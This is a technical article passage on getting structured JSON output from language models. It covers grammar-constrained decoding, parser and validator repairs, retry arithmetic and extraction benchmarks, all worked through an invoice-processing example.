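In every comparison with the same prompt and format, average accuracy with the mask was at least as high as without it. The choice between the three methods sometimes mattered far more. On the four-name puzzle, Llama3-8B got 2.0% right when it reasoned inside the JSON object, 71.0% when it reasoned in prose and then switched, and 71.3% with a second call. The mask was on in all three cases, so it can't explain the 69-point gap. Qwen3.5-9B got 88.9%, 92.8% and 91.6%, in the same order. Reasoning inside a data format seems to reduce accuracy most in older and smaller models.

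The experiments also separated two kinds of constraint. A format constraint fixes the shape of the object but lets the answer be any text. A validity constraint restricts the answer itself, for example to exactly four letters. When Llama3-8B reasoned in prose first, the format constraint left its score at 53.6%, while the validity constraint raised it to 71.0%. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". With the four-letter rule in the grammar, it wrote "oyaa".

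Sorting is closer to the shop's task, and there the mask barely changed accuracy. Four Qwen models labelled movie reviews as positive or negative. When their output was restricted to those two words, three scored exactly the same as without a mask and the fourth rose from 94.6% to 94.8%, because the models were already answering with a bare label. Nguyen and colleagues then banned the two labels that the prompt asked for and allowed only substitutes such as "good" and "disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. They were testing content filtering, but renaming the labels in a schema without updating the prompt would probably have a similar effect.

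The theorem doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" raised one Qwen model's average score on competition math from 81.9% to 84.3% and lowered another's from 62.2% to 55.6%. The scores varied a lot between runs, so either change may be partly noise. The exact figures also aren't a reliable guide to invoices, since the schemas had only one or two fields and the tasks were puzzles and math.

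### Small models and the constraint tax

A study from May 2026 seems to contradict the theorem. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three very small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on simple synthetic problems. One condition asked for JSON in the prompt, and another enforced a schema by masking. This is what became of every 1,000 replies:

| | Valid and right | Valid but wrong | Invalid |
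|---|---|---|---|
| JSON requested in the prompt | 120 | 495 | 385 |
| Schema enforced by masking | 110 | 889 | 0 or 1 |

Counting only correct answers that a program could use, accuracy went from 12.0% to 11.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. The headline drop, from 19.7% to 11.0%, is larger because the 19.7% includes correct answers inside malformed objects, which a strict parser would have rejected. Valid but wrong replies rose by nearly 400 in every 1,000, as almost all of the failures that software could have detected became undetectable.

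Ray's calendar test is harder to explain. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to turn each request into a calendar entry with fields such as date, time and duration. When the prompt requested JSON, all 200 entries were valid and 91.5% were correct. When the schema was enforced, all 200 were still valid, but only 48.0% were correct. Nearly all the errors were in the duration. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting produced an entry of 180 minutes.

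If the prompt had been the same and the grammar had permitted everything that the validator accepted, the theorem would rule this out, because the mask has almost nothing to remove when a model already produces valid output every time. Something else must have changed, and Ray does not isolate what. The order of the fields may be one cause. A JSON validator accepts them in any order, whereas many constrained decoders impose the schema's order. Ray's prompt gives the duration first, but the schema puts it after the date and start time. A grammar that fixed this order would exclude entries that the validator accepts, as with the code fence. The serving software may also matter, since one of the three models in the main test scored differently on two engines that enforced the same schema.

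Whatever the cause, a developer who tracked only the share of valid output would have seen 100% before and after, and missed that the calendar was now wrong half the time. Ray recommends measuring accuracy with the plain prompt before turning on the constraint.

### Reasoning first, format second

Reddy and colleagues attribute losses from masking to low feasible mass, or Z, which is the total probability the model gives to the tokens the grammar allows. If a model would most likely begin with "The answer is" but the grammar requires a brace, Z may be close to zero. The model then continues from text it would almost never have written, which may make its later choices worse. They measure the distortion at each step as log(1/Z), which is 0 when Z is 1 and about 4.6 when Z is 0.01, and show that it adds up over the reply.

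In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only an object containing the answer. With constrained decoding, it returns 27. When it first writes a free draft and then fills in the object with the draft in view, it returns 14, which is correct. Reddy and colleagues attribute the error to low feasible mass. A simpler explanation is that the model may have answered too early, since 27 is the result of the first step, dividing 81 by 3, and the object has no room for the remaining steps.

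Both findings can be true because they use different baselines. The theorem compares the masked model with an unmasked one that gets credit only for replies in the required format. An unmasked reply of "The answer is 14" gets no credit, even if 14 is correct, so masking can't make the result worse. A person reading that reply would count it as correct, so if the masked model then gives a wrong answer, they would count that as a loss caused by the format.

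Whoever is right, the remedy is to let the model write a free draft before it produces the constrained output. Reddy and colleagues tested this with six models on four sets of math and logic problems, and average accuracy rose from 32.9% with constrained decoding alone to 43.5%. A model with 1 billion parameters went from 15.2% to 39.0% on grade-school math. Ray recommends the same approach after a smaller experiment. The draft requires a longer reply or a second call. The movie-review results suggest that this may not be worth it for a five-label classifier, but an invoice that needs arithmetic or a choice between several dates is closer to the math problems.

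### Where the loud failures go

Masking can leave the chance of a right answer unchanged and still make a pipeline more dangerous. Suppose the shop wants a bare label and the right one is "billing". Without masking, the model starts with the token "bill" half the time and always continues to "billing". The other half of the time, it starts with "re". After "re", it writes "returns", a permitted but wrong label, one time in five. Otherwise it writes "regarding your kettle" and continues in prose.

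The mask allows both first tokens, because "re" is the beginning of a valid label. So Z is 1 at the first step and the probabilities don't change. After "re", the mask blocks "regarding", Z is 0.2, and the probability of "returns" rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.2, or 1.

| | Right label | Wrong label | Unparseable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mask | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| With the mask | 50% | 50% | 0% |

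The theorem holds, since the right label is exactly as likely as before. But the formula in the proof applies to every answer the grammar permits, including the wrong ones, so their probability can't fall either. Without the mask, the shop would have had 4,000 detectable failures and 1,000 silent errors on 10,000 messages. With the mask, every output is valid, but there are 5,000 silent errors, five times as many.

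Discarding the unparseable replies and rerunning the model until one parsed would have given 83% right answers and 17% wrong, because five in six of the replies that parse are right. The mask does worse because it works one token at a time. By the time it blocks "regarding", the model has already output "re" and cannot undo it.

The same shift occurred in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. The next table uses their results for the eight-name puzzle, with the reasoning inside the JSON object and only the format constrained. The silent-error figures are the share of replies that parsed minus the share that were correct.

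| Model | Right, before and after masking | Silent errors, before and after | Unparseable, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0% → 1.8% | 0% → 98.2% | 100% → 0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% → 15.6% | 0% → 84.4% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% → 34.4% | 65.6% → 65.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.3% → 60.9% | 19.1% → 38.4% | 39.6% → 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.3% → 79.3% | 13.1% → 14.5% | 17.6% → 6.2% |

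Masking never lowered the share of right answers, but it turned Llama3-8B from a system that obviously didn't work into one that returned valid, wrong answers 98% of the time. For Qwen3.5-27B, nearly all of the replies that masking made valid were right. The result depends on how well each model can do the task in the required format. Gemma2-9B, which did badly here, went from 0% to 86.7% on grade-school math when the mask was on and the answer had to be a whole number. The 6.2% of replies from the largest model that still didn't parse were probably cut off by a token limit, although the paper doesn't explain them.

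Large current models rarely break the format, so masking changes few of their replies. At GLM-5.2's repair rate, it would turn 280 format failures a day into correctly formatted records. If these records were as accurate as the rest, about 16 of them would contain an error. But if the model tended to break the format on confusing invoices, and half of these records were wrong, masking would add 140 silent failures a day.

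This affects where a developer should put each rule. Braces, field names and the list of labels can go in the grammar at little risk, provided the list has a label for items that fit nowhere else. But once the grammar enforces a rule about a field's content, a violation can no longer warn of a problem. Suppose a bank account number must have eight digits and a smudge on the scanned invoice hides one. If the rule is in the validator, a seven-digit number gets rejected and somebody can look at the invoice. If it is in the grammar, the model has to supply an eighth digit. The four-letter rule worked well in the name puzzle because the model had already written down the missing letter, whereas it has no way to recover the smudged digit.

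A business that runs its own models can keep part of the warning by recording Z. In the two-token example, Z is 0.2 at the second step for every wrong label and 1 at every step for every right one. Real values would not separate right from wrong so cleanly, since Z is also low when the model would otherwise have opened with a greeting or a code fence. A low value in the middle of an account number would be more worrying than one at the opening brace.

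## What parsers, validators and retries repair

In many pipelines, the developer puts the schema in the prompt instead of using constrained decoding, and ordinary code repairs or rejects what the model returns. Pipelines that do use constrained decoding still need some of this code, because a grammar can't check that the line items on an invoice add up to the total. A typical repair chain removes the code fence, finds the JSON object, parses it, checks each field's type and limits, checks the rules that link fields, calls the model again if something failed, and sets aside whatever still fails. Every step rescues some records, but nearly every step can also turn a failure that would have been noticed into an error that isn't.

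### A repair loop in numbers

Verma tracked each attempt in such a loop. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models answered questions from two public question sets, one on general knowledge and one on company filings. Each run had three steps, each with its own schema: identify the people and things in the question, gather facts about them, and write an answer. When a reply failed validation, code sent it back to the model with the error message, up to three times.

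The models made 3,997 attempts, and 1,126 of them (28.2%) failed:

| Main reason for rejection | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text or list outside its length limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier that broke a required pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| Returned schema | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the object | 9 | 0.8% |
| Label outside the list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other unreadable reply | 1 | 0.1% |

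Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the failures. Without it, the failure rate is 9.3%. Models with similar failure rates failed for different reasons, so a developer can't choose which repair to build from the rate alone. GPT-4o-mini, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o all failed on 14–16% of attempts, but GPT-4o-mini mostly broke the identifier pattern, Sonnet 4.6 mostly exceeded length limits, and GPT-4o mostly returned the schema.

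The loop fixed most of this, and 948 of 973 runs completed all three steps. But Verma never scored the content, so records that fit the schema could still contain any number of wrong answers. The study covers only formats that a prompt requests, and it has no comparison group that retried without the error message. Verma worked alone and wrote both the schemas and the program that sorted the failures. In a blind check of 100 failures, Verma's own labels differed from the program's on 31, mostly because a reader can't easily see that a text is a few characters too long.

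### Removing fences and finding the object

The prompt told the models to return only JSON, with no code fences, but Haiku 4.5 put a fence around all 475 of its first attempts. Deleting a fence takes almost no work, and it is safe if the code changes only the start and end of the reply, which leaves any fence inside a customer's message intact.

When Verma removed the fences from the 681 fenced replies and validated them again, only 327 (48.0%) passed. Nearly all of the other 354 broke a length limit, an error the fence had hidden. The pass rate varied by model, with 37 of Sonnet 5's 41 fenced replies passing, compared with 290 of Haiku 4.5's 640.

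Hidden failures can also make a better prompt look worse. When Verma added examples of right and wrong formatting to Haiku 4.5's prompt, fences fell from 49.0% of attempts to 25.0%, while visible length failures rose from 14.4% to 22.7%. But when length failures hidden by fences are included, the rate barely changed, from 37.8% to 36.9%. The comparison was small and unmatched, but it suggests that the new prompt exposed the overlong fields rather than causing them.

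If prose surrounds the object, code has to work out where the object starts and ends. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2025) kept only the text between the outermost braces, which fails if the reply contains two objects. In *templar* (2026), a study of radiology report templates, a strict parser rejected 115 replies, 17 of which contained two objects because the model had started its answer again.

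### Mending broken JSON

Tolerant parsing libraries also repair the JSON itself. The library used in *GutenOCR* (2026), a document-reading system, handles missing commas, comments and unbalanced brackets. Restoring a comma is usually harmless, but a missing bracket at the end often means that the reply was cut off at the token limit. Closing the bracket then produces a valid record that lacks its last fields or rows.

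The fallback code in *templar* keeps only the complete parts of a broken reply. One list it recovered had 1,719 entries, only six of them distinct. The model had probably repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and the repair turned an obvious failure into valid data.

A better response to truncation is to raise the limit and run the item again. *TeXFix-Bench* (2026), a test of models that repair the source code of documents, did this for 1,947 replies that had reached a limit of 4,096 tokens. With a limit of 16,384, 77% of the new replies produced a document that compiled. But a reply that isn't cut off can still leave things out. In an example from *When Can Text Replace Vision?* (2026), a model listing the links in a diagram ran out of tokens on its first attempt. The second attempt finished and was valid, but for one box it gave only two of the five outgoing links and added a wrong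 one.

Some repair code also renames fields. In *HUGO-CS*, Price, Miller and colleagues (2026) used a model to extract experiments from papers on cold spraying, a way of coating and repairing metal parts. When a reply lacked an expected field and contained an unexpected one, code compared the two names and treated them as the same field if their similarity was at least 0.8 out of 1. This turned `Laser_PWR_Value` into `Laser_Power_Value`. The renaming repaired 78 experiments, and the researchers found no wrong matches above the threshold.

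Invoice field names are more alike. `net_amount` and `tax_amount` score exactly 0.8 by the similarity measure in Python's standard library. If the schema calls the net amount `subtotal`, but a model writes `net_amount` and leaves out the tax, the same rule would record the net amount as tax.

*Springdrift* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents, argues against such repairs in general because they pile up as special cases and silently accept gradual changes in the model's format. The software instead rejects any reply that breaks the schema and asks the model again. A team that prefers repairs can at least log each one, so that a sudden rise in renamed fields is visible.

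### Types and limits

A validator next checks each field by itself, for example that the total is a number and the label is on the list. Range checks can also catch wrong values. In *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026), a model sometimes misplaced a decimal point. Code compared each value with its permitted range and sent only the out-of-range fields back to the model, with the expected units and range.

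Converting a value is riskier than checking it. "1.250" means 1,250 on a German invoice, but most software reads it as 1.25. When Hemmer and colleagues converted the amounts on receipts, some labels failed the checks even after a person had corrected them, most often because periods and commas were confused. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends storing the text exactly as printed next to the converted value, and never letting the conversion silently repair unclear text.

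Sometimes validation fails because the length limit is too low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 28 of 178 attempts (15.7%) in Verma's tests, mostly because a text was slightly too long. Verma then raised the limits from 250 or 400 characters to between 800 and 1,200 and validated the same stored replies again, and only 10 failed (5.6%). The failures are real if the limit comes from a database column, but if somebody guessed it, the developer should measure typical lengths and set a new one. Cutting the text to fit would also remove the error, but it could delete an important part of a note.

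Plausibility limits can reject correct values too. Price and colleagues flagged measurements far from the average for their material. One was for a sample of pure aluminum that stretched by 60.3% before breaking, compared with an average of 4.7% for its class. The value was correct, and was unusual because the metal had gone through an extra treatment.

### Rules across fields

Rules that link fields can catch errors in values that look fine individually. On an invoice, the line items should add up to the net amount, net plus tax should equal the total, and net times the tax rate should equal the tax. Hemmer and colleagues tested rules like these on receipts, with a tolerance of 0.5% for rounding. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on one collection of receipts and tried it on new ones. For every 100 receipts, their percentages work out as follows:

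| | Fully correct | At least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every rule | 71 | 14 |
| Broke a rule | 3 | 12 |

The rules were useful: they caught 12 of the 26 faulty receipts, though they also rejected 3 good ones. The other 14 faulty receipts passed, partly because the code skips any rule that needs a missing field, so a model that extracts very little can pass. A 12-billion-parameter model without the special training passed on 44% of receipts, but only 4.5% of those were fully correct.

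Arithmetic checks also leave much of an invoice untested. In the running example, they cover four of the twelve fields: net, tax, rate and total. If errors were spread evenly, 400 of the day's 600 wrong fields would be in the other eight. A few of these have their own rules. A due date should not fall before the invoice date, and international bank account numbers contain check digits that reveal a single misread digit.

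Hemmer and colleagues also required every value to appear word for word in the receipt's text. This rule catches invented numbers but not a due date copied into the invoice-date field. On a harder set of receipts, it removed 39% of the trained model's outputs but raised the share of fully correct outputs only from 16.9% to 19.7%.

Counting can be very effective if the pipeline has the right number to compare with. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) had models write a large nested JSON file with records for several tenants. When a grammar fixed only the shape of the file, every output from Gemma 4 12B was valid JSON, but 36 of 48 left out all 24 records of one tenant. When the grammar also fixed the number of tenants, all 48 were correct.

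An extraction can break a rule even when the model has read the document correctly. Among the receipts whose labels a person had corrected, 3.5% in one collection and 4.5% in the other still broke a rule. Besides the number formats, Hemmer and colleagues found discounts that the schema had no place for, unreadable amounts, and receipts whose own arithmetic was wrong. At the lower rate, the shop would reject 350 invoices a day even if the model read every one perfectly. Errors can also cancel out, so the arithmetic could work even when a number appears nowhere on the page. Lonkar therefore wants arithmetic checks reported separately from the evidence for each value.

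The order of the checks affects what a developer learns from them. Verma's validator checked rules involving more than one field only after every field had passed on its own. All 2,875 replies that passed the field checks also satisfied those rules, but it never tested the other 1,122 against them.

### The arithmetic of retries

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of a format failure, four in a row fail with probability 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. At 10,000 invoices a day, the shop would see this about once every 16 days.

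The same 5% failure rate can arise if 1% of invoices always fail and the rest fail about 4% of the time. After four attempts, that 1% still fails, which is 100 invoices a day. First attempts fail equally often in both situations, so to tell them apart a developer has to look at how many invoices still fail after the last attempt.

Some of Haiku 4.5's failures persisted in this way. All 475 of its first attempts failed, and retries repaired 451 of them. The other 24 failed four times in a row, the last time because a field exceeded its length limit. That field had been too long on every attempt, but the first two error messages were usually only about the unreadable JSON that the fence had caused. In 23 of the 24 cases, the model received only one message about the length before its attempts ran out. Removing the fence before validating would have put the length error in the first message.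 Verma recommends this but did not test it.

The successful repairs also took many extra attempts. A run needs at least three attempts, one for each step, and Haiku 4.5 used 9.36 per completed run.

A retry loop stops at the first valid reply, whether or not that reply is right. Let c be the chance that an attempt is right, w the chance that it is valid but wrong, and r = 1 − c − w the chance that the validator rejects it. The loop ends with a right answer at once with probability c, after one rejection with probability rc, after two with probability r²c, and so on. If the loop can run for as long as it needs, the total is

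c + rc + r²c + … = c / (1 − r) = c / (c + w)

In the two-token masking example, c was 0.5 and w was 0.1, so the formula gives 0.5/0.6, or 83% as before, compared with 50% under masking.

With c = 0.90 and w = 0.04, the result is 0.90/0.94, or 95.7%. For the shop's 10,000 invoices, that means:

| | Right | Valid but wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 9,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Retry until valid | 9,574 | 426 | 0 |

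The retries correct 574 invoices and add 26 silent errors, which is worthwhile if a clerk would otherwise have to process all 600. They don't fix the original 400 errors, because the loop runs only on replies that fail validation. Only a better validator can reduce those. If a new rule caught half of them, w would fall to 0.02 and accuracy after retries would rise to 0.90/0.92, or 97.8%.

The formula assumes that all items are equally hard. If the 600 rejected invoices are mostly bad scans, on which a valid reply is right only half the time, the retries add 300 silent errors instead of 26. Hemmer and colleagues got a worse result when they gave their 12-billion-parameter model sixteen attempts per receipt at a temperature of 1. At least one attempt passed the rules for 83% of receipts, up from 44% with a single attempt, but only 3.6% of the passing receipts were fully correct. For every 100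 receipts, the extra attempts added one correct record and 38 faulty ones.

Retries are most dangerous when the invoice itself doesn't add up. The true figures can't pass the sum rule, so any record the loop accepts is wrong, perhaps because the model changed an amount to make the sum work. An invoice that fails the sum rule twice with the same figures should go to a person.

### What the error message adds

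Most retry loops send the error back to the model along with the failed reply. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a pipeline that reads papers on solar cells, allows three retries at temperature zero, and attaches the history of errors. The prompt has to change between retries because, at that setting, an identical prompt would usually give an identical reply.

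Verma's results can't show how much the message helped in general. It very probably helped Haiku 4.5 leave out the fences, because they surrounded all 475 of its first attempts but only 165 of its second attempts.

Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, ran the missing comparison between retries with and without feedback, but on a different task, writing programs for a simulated robot arm. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model five more tries at each of 252 failed programs. Trying again without feedback recovered 68.3%. Advice that matched the error recovered 85.3%, and advice meant for a different error recovered 86.1%, so the model seems to have benefited from general tips about the task, which a developer could put in the original prompt. Showing the model its failed program and asking for an edit recovered only 21.4%. On a task that required a different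 grip, the tips cut recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

The content of the error message mattered more in Ray and Goyal (2026), *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*. Models had to write short lists of commands to win a text adventure game. A 14-billion-parameter model won 28% of games within four calls when it received a plain error message. Pointing out the faulty command raised this to 36%, and also listing the commands allowed at that point raised it to 72%. On a smaller set of games, allowing eight calls instead of four with plain messages won no extra games. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), by contrast, silent retries worked better than error messages, because models often repeated an invalid query after seeing it.

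These tasks are very different from processing invoices, but they suggest that an error message helps most when it includes information the model can use, such as the list of five permitted labels. There is no such list for an amount, and if the message gave the expected total as 1,200, the model could simply write that number.

### Setting items aside

Items that still fail after the last attempt should go into a separate queue, where the failures stay visible. The queue is more useful if each item comes with a reason. For example, Mustafa's extractor records that it found no candidate for a field, or that it found several, and lists them.

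Withholding a doubtful value works much better than attaching a warning to it, at least if another model reads it next. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven models answered counting questions by querying a catalog that sometimes ignored part of the query and returned a wrong count. With these faults present, 74.0% of the answers were wrong. When software checked each count and warned the model about any that failed, 70.1% were still wrong. When the software withheld the failed counts, only 1.7% were wrong, and the models mostly replied that they couldn't determine the number.

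Long replies are more likely to break, so the queue holds a disproportionate share of them. In the cold-spray project, the model's reply was unreadable for 37 papers. Price and colleagues read these papers by hand and found 261 experiments in 33 of them, about eight per paper, compared with about three per paper where the reply was readable. Dropping the failures would have removed some of the papers with the most experiments. For the shop, the equivalent is an invoice with forty lines, which is probably also one of the larger payments.

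### Moving work out of the model

A developer can also reduce errors by asking the model to write less. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that summarizes the logs of industrial work shifts for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. In the prototype, a model received the whole log and wrote the whole summary. All the outputs were valid JSON, but none met the data contract, the list of sections that the later programs needed. Required sections lacked their fields or held empty lists. The next crew could have read that nothing was pending when the model had left the pending work out.

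A grammar that required at least one event in each section would have forced the model to invent one after a quiet shift.

The engineers instead put every output field in a spreadsheet and asked whether its value already existed in the log. For over half of the fields it did. They then split the work into four passes:

1. Code copies the existing values, such as times, descriptions and severity levels.
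2. The model decides which section each log entry belongs in and fills in the fields that need judgment, using the entry's ID.
3. Code merges the two. If the model has returned a different value for a copied field, the code keeps the one from the log and records the conflict.
4. The model links each conclusion to the log entries behind it. Microsoft calls this pass the least validated.

The share of summaries that met the contract rose from 0% to 47%. All the remaining failures came from shifts in which the operator had logged no conditions, so the sections stayed empty. The engineers changed the code to write an entry stating what it had checked and that it had found nothing. The share then rose to 73% and later to 100%, where it stayed with a different model.

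The logs were synthetic. The contract requires only that each section has content, so an output that put an event in the wrong category would still satisfy it. The most certain gain is that the copied fields always match the log, because the model no longer writes them.

The shop could divide its work in a similar way. If a supplier sends invoices as XML, a format in which every value has a named tag, code may be able to read all twelve fields. Mustafa's extractor, which uses a short list of synonyms and no language model, kept its perfect score on the PubMed records after the renaming that broke the older patterns. But it found only 0.2% of the values on web pages about films, where the label and the value sit in separate elements.

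For a PDF, the model can identify the supplier, and code can look up the tax number, currency and bank account in the supplier file. That leaves nine fields for the model to read. At 99.5% accuracy on each, with independent errors, about 440 invoices a day would contain a mistake instead of 580. Letting code calculate the total from the net amount and the tax is less wise. The calculated total would always satisfy the sum rule, even when a misread net amount made it wrong, so the shop would lose one of its few checks on the amounts.

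## Wrong values in well-formed extractions

A record can pass every check in a pipeline and still contain the wrong supplier, date or amount. The invoice example has so far assumed that the model gets 99.5% of fields right. Researchers measure this kind of accuracy with extraction benchmarks, collections of documents that each have a schema and a reference answer. The main result is usually value accuracy, the share of fields whose content is correct, not just well formed. Published results range from 4.6% to 98%, partly because the documents differ and partly because teams count differently.

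### Valid JSON and correct values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured both validity and value accuracy for 21 models. The benchmark has 5,000 tasks about Wikipedia passages, 209 about document pages and 115 about recorded meetings. The models received the pages and meetings as checked text, so misread scans and misheard speech barely affect the results. The researchers turned reasoning off where they could.

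A program parses each reply and validates it against the schema. A reply that fails either test gets zero for its values. The program then splits the record into single values, each with an address such as "second director, nationality", and compares them with the reference answer. Value accuracy is the share that match exactly. Six other metrics cover schema compliance, data types, missing fields, extra fields, partial credit for shared words, and whether the whole record is perfect.

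The table shows the model with the highest value accuracy on each kind of source. The averages give more weight to complex schemas.

| Source | Model | Fits the schema | Values exactly right | Records perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Document pages | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | under 1% |

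On text, GPT-5.4 returned valid output 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its records were entirely correct. With text and document pages combined, 19 of the 21 models got fewer than half of their records entirely correct. Model size was a poor guide to accuracy. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 79.8% on text, and GPT-5 scored 79.5%. In a side test of three models, constrained decoding changed value accuracy by at most 3.3 points.

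JigsawStack, the company that ran the benchmark, also entered its own model, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall.

### How much of the gap comes from scoring

The gap between valid and correct output has several sources besides hallucination, the term Singh and colleagues use for it. One is that invalid replies score zero. On text, GPT-OSS-20B fell 31 points short of full marks, but about 14% of its replies broke the schema, so nearly half of the shortfall came from format errors that software would have detected.

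Exact matching also counts differences in wording as errors. In one task, a passage calls Hal Ashby an American film director, another calls Ciro Ippolito Italian, and the model must say whether they share a nationality. If the model gives Ashby's nationality as "United States" instead of "American", exact matching marks the value wrong. The partial-credit metric also gives zero, because the two answers have no words in common.

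In the same task, the program also compares lists by position, so it marks both names and both nationalities wrong if a model puts Ippolito first, even though the order doesn't matter here. The schema requires a sentence of reasoning too, and if the reference answer includes one, a model is unlikely to match it word for word.

Partial credit doesn't separate real errors from harmless differences in wording. In one meeting, the target market was "15 to 35 years" and a model wrote "25 to 35", which scores 0.57 by the benchmark's formula. In another, the deadline was "December 1st" and a model wrote "First of December", which is correct but scores 0.40.

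Wording probably matters most for the meeting transcripts. Models are typically asked for the key technical decisions and the tasks people took on, and one reference answer is "Write baseline for prototype". Two careful people would phrase such an answer differently, so the 23.7% is poor evidence of how well models copy a number from an invoice. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came first on the transcripts, had helped prepare and check the reference answers, which may have made their wording more like its own.

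The reference answers also contain some mistakes. Singh and colleagues estimate a residual error rate of about 3% for the text tasks, which could explain at most about 3 of the 17.5 points that GPT-5.4 lost there. Invalid replies explain almost none. The remaining points, at least 14, are some mixture of real errors, different wording and reordered lists. Singh and colleagues give examples of real errors and different wording, but don't report how common any of the three is.

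A difference in wording can be an error in a pipeline. If the shop's supplier file lists "Hartley Kitchens Ltd" and the model writes "Hartley Kitchens", a person would see the same company, but an exact lookup would find no match, and the pipeline might create a second supplier. If a field allows only certain values, such as currency codes, the schema can list them. For names, the shop needs a matching rule and should test the model's output after applying it.

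### Easier documents

Short, clean documents give much better results. Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) at IBM built *VAREX* from 1,777 one-page US government forms, which they filled in with invented names, dates and amounts. The median form has 11 fields, about as many as the shop's invoices. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, got 98.0% of the fields right from images of the pages, and 82.8% of its records were perfect. If the errors had been independent, about 79% of the records would have been perfect, so the errors clustered only a little. If the same share of the shop's invoices had errors, that would be about 1,720 invoices a day, compared with the 580 assumed so far.

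*LLMStructBench* is easier still in some ways. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) used 995 synthetic emails, such as sick-leave notices and support requests, each of which states every fact the schema requires. They tested 22 open models and GPT-4o, all now old. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B tied for first with an F1 score of 0.96, but only about 52% of their records were completely right. An email has six or seven values on average, so if 96% of values had been correct and the errors independent, about 77% of the records would have been perfect. The F1 score is higher than the share of correct values because it also counts correct field names and gives partial credit for near misses. A value accuracy of about 90% would fit the 52% better.

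Goh and Mueller (2025) report the same contrast in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*. They work at Cleanlab, which sells software for detecting errors in model output. They tested five OpenAI and Google models on four datasets whose reference answers they had checked. The table gives the best result for whole records on three of these datasets, GPT-5's result on the insurance claims, and the best VAREX result.

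| Task | Model | Fields right | Whole records right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-page forms (VAREX) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 82.8% |
| Describing data tables | Gemini 3 Pro | 96.4% | 77% |
| Entities in financial news | GPT-5 | 94.9% | 70% |
| Personal data in text | GPT-5 | 97.9% | 46% |
| Insurance claims | GPT-5 | 76.7% | 30% |

GPT-5 got nearly the same share of fields right on personal data as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on the forms, but it got far fewer whole records right. The personal-data task has 56 categories, most of them presumably empty for any one text. A model gets credit for each category it correctly leaves blank, which raises the field score without making the record more useful. Comparing vendors by field accuracy therefore requires knowing how many of the fields were blank.

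### The benchmarks named ExtractBench

Two unrelated benchmarks share the name *ExtractBench*, and their headline results are very different. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) at Contextual AI published one of them in February. It has 35 documents and five schemas, including one for company financial reports with 369 fields. Across six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, only 4.6% of fields passed.

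Most of that failure was easy to detect. No model returned a valid record for any of the seven financial reports, which account for 84% of the fields scored. Without those reports, the pass rate is 28.0%. That rate still includes ten credit agreements that both Claude models failed completely, because Anthropic's service rejected nearly all documents of that length. The other four models passed 81–87% of the fields in the same agreements. Of all 210 attempts, 103 produced no valid record, mostly because of empty replies, stray commas or page limits. The vendors' structured-output modes produced even fewer valid records, largely because they rejected schemas.

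Ferguson and colleagues report 72.9% accuracy among valid records. By the paper's own counts, the 107 valid records should contain 1,874 schema fields, and 844 of them (45%) passed, so the 72.9% must be based on a smaller set of fields. The scoring also penalizes nested lists heavily. For sports results, 90% of the records were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed, although many individual values were correct. The benchmark is good evidence that models of that time failed on very large schemas, but it doesn't give a usable rate of silent errors.

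The other *ExtractBench*, which Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) at LlamaIndex published in July, is larger and scored more leniently. It has 370 documents of 67 types, from receipts to bankruptcy filings. The scoring program matches list rows in whatever order gives the fewest errors and converts common date formats before comparing them. The table shows F1 scores for five of the 14 systems, by document length.

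| System | Up to 10 pages | 11–50 pages | Over 50 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6% | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 94.2% | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1% | 79.2% | 88.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9% | 69.8% | 27.9% |

The commercial extraction services LlamaExtract and Reducto were the only systems to score above 90% on the longest documents. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents, which can write and run programs as they work. Gemini 3.5 Flash received the document and schema in a single call. LlamaIndex, which makes the winning system, LlamaExtract, also chose the documents, wrote the schemas and ran the test. Only 20 documents have more than 50 pages, so a different 20 could give a different ranking.

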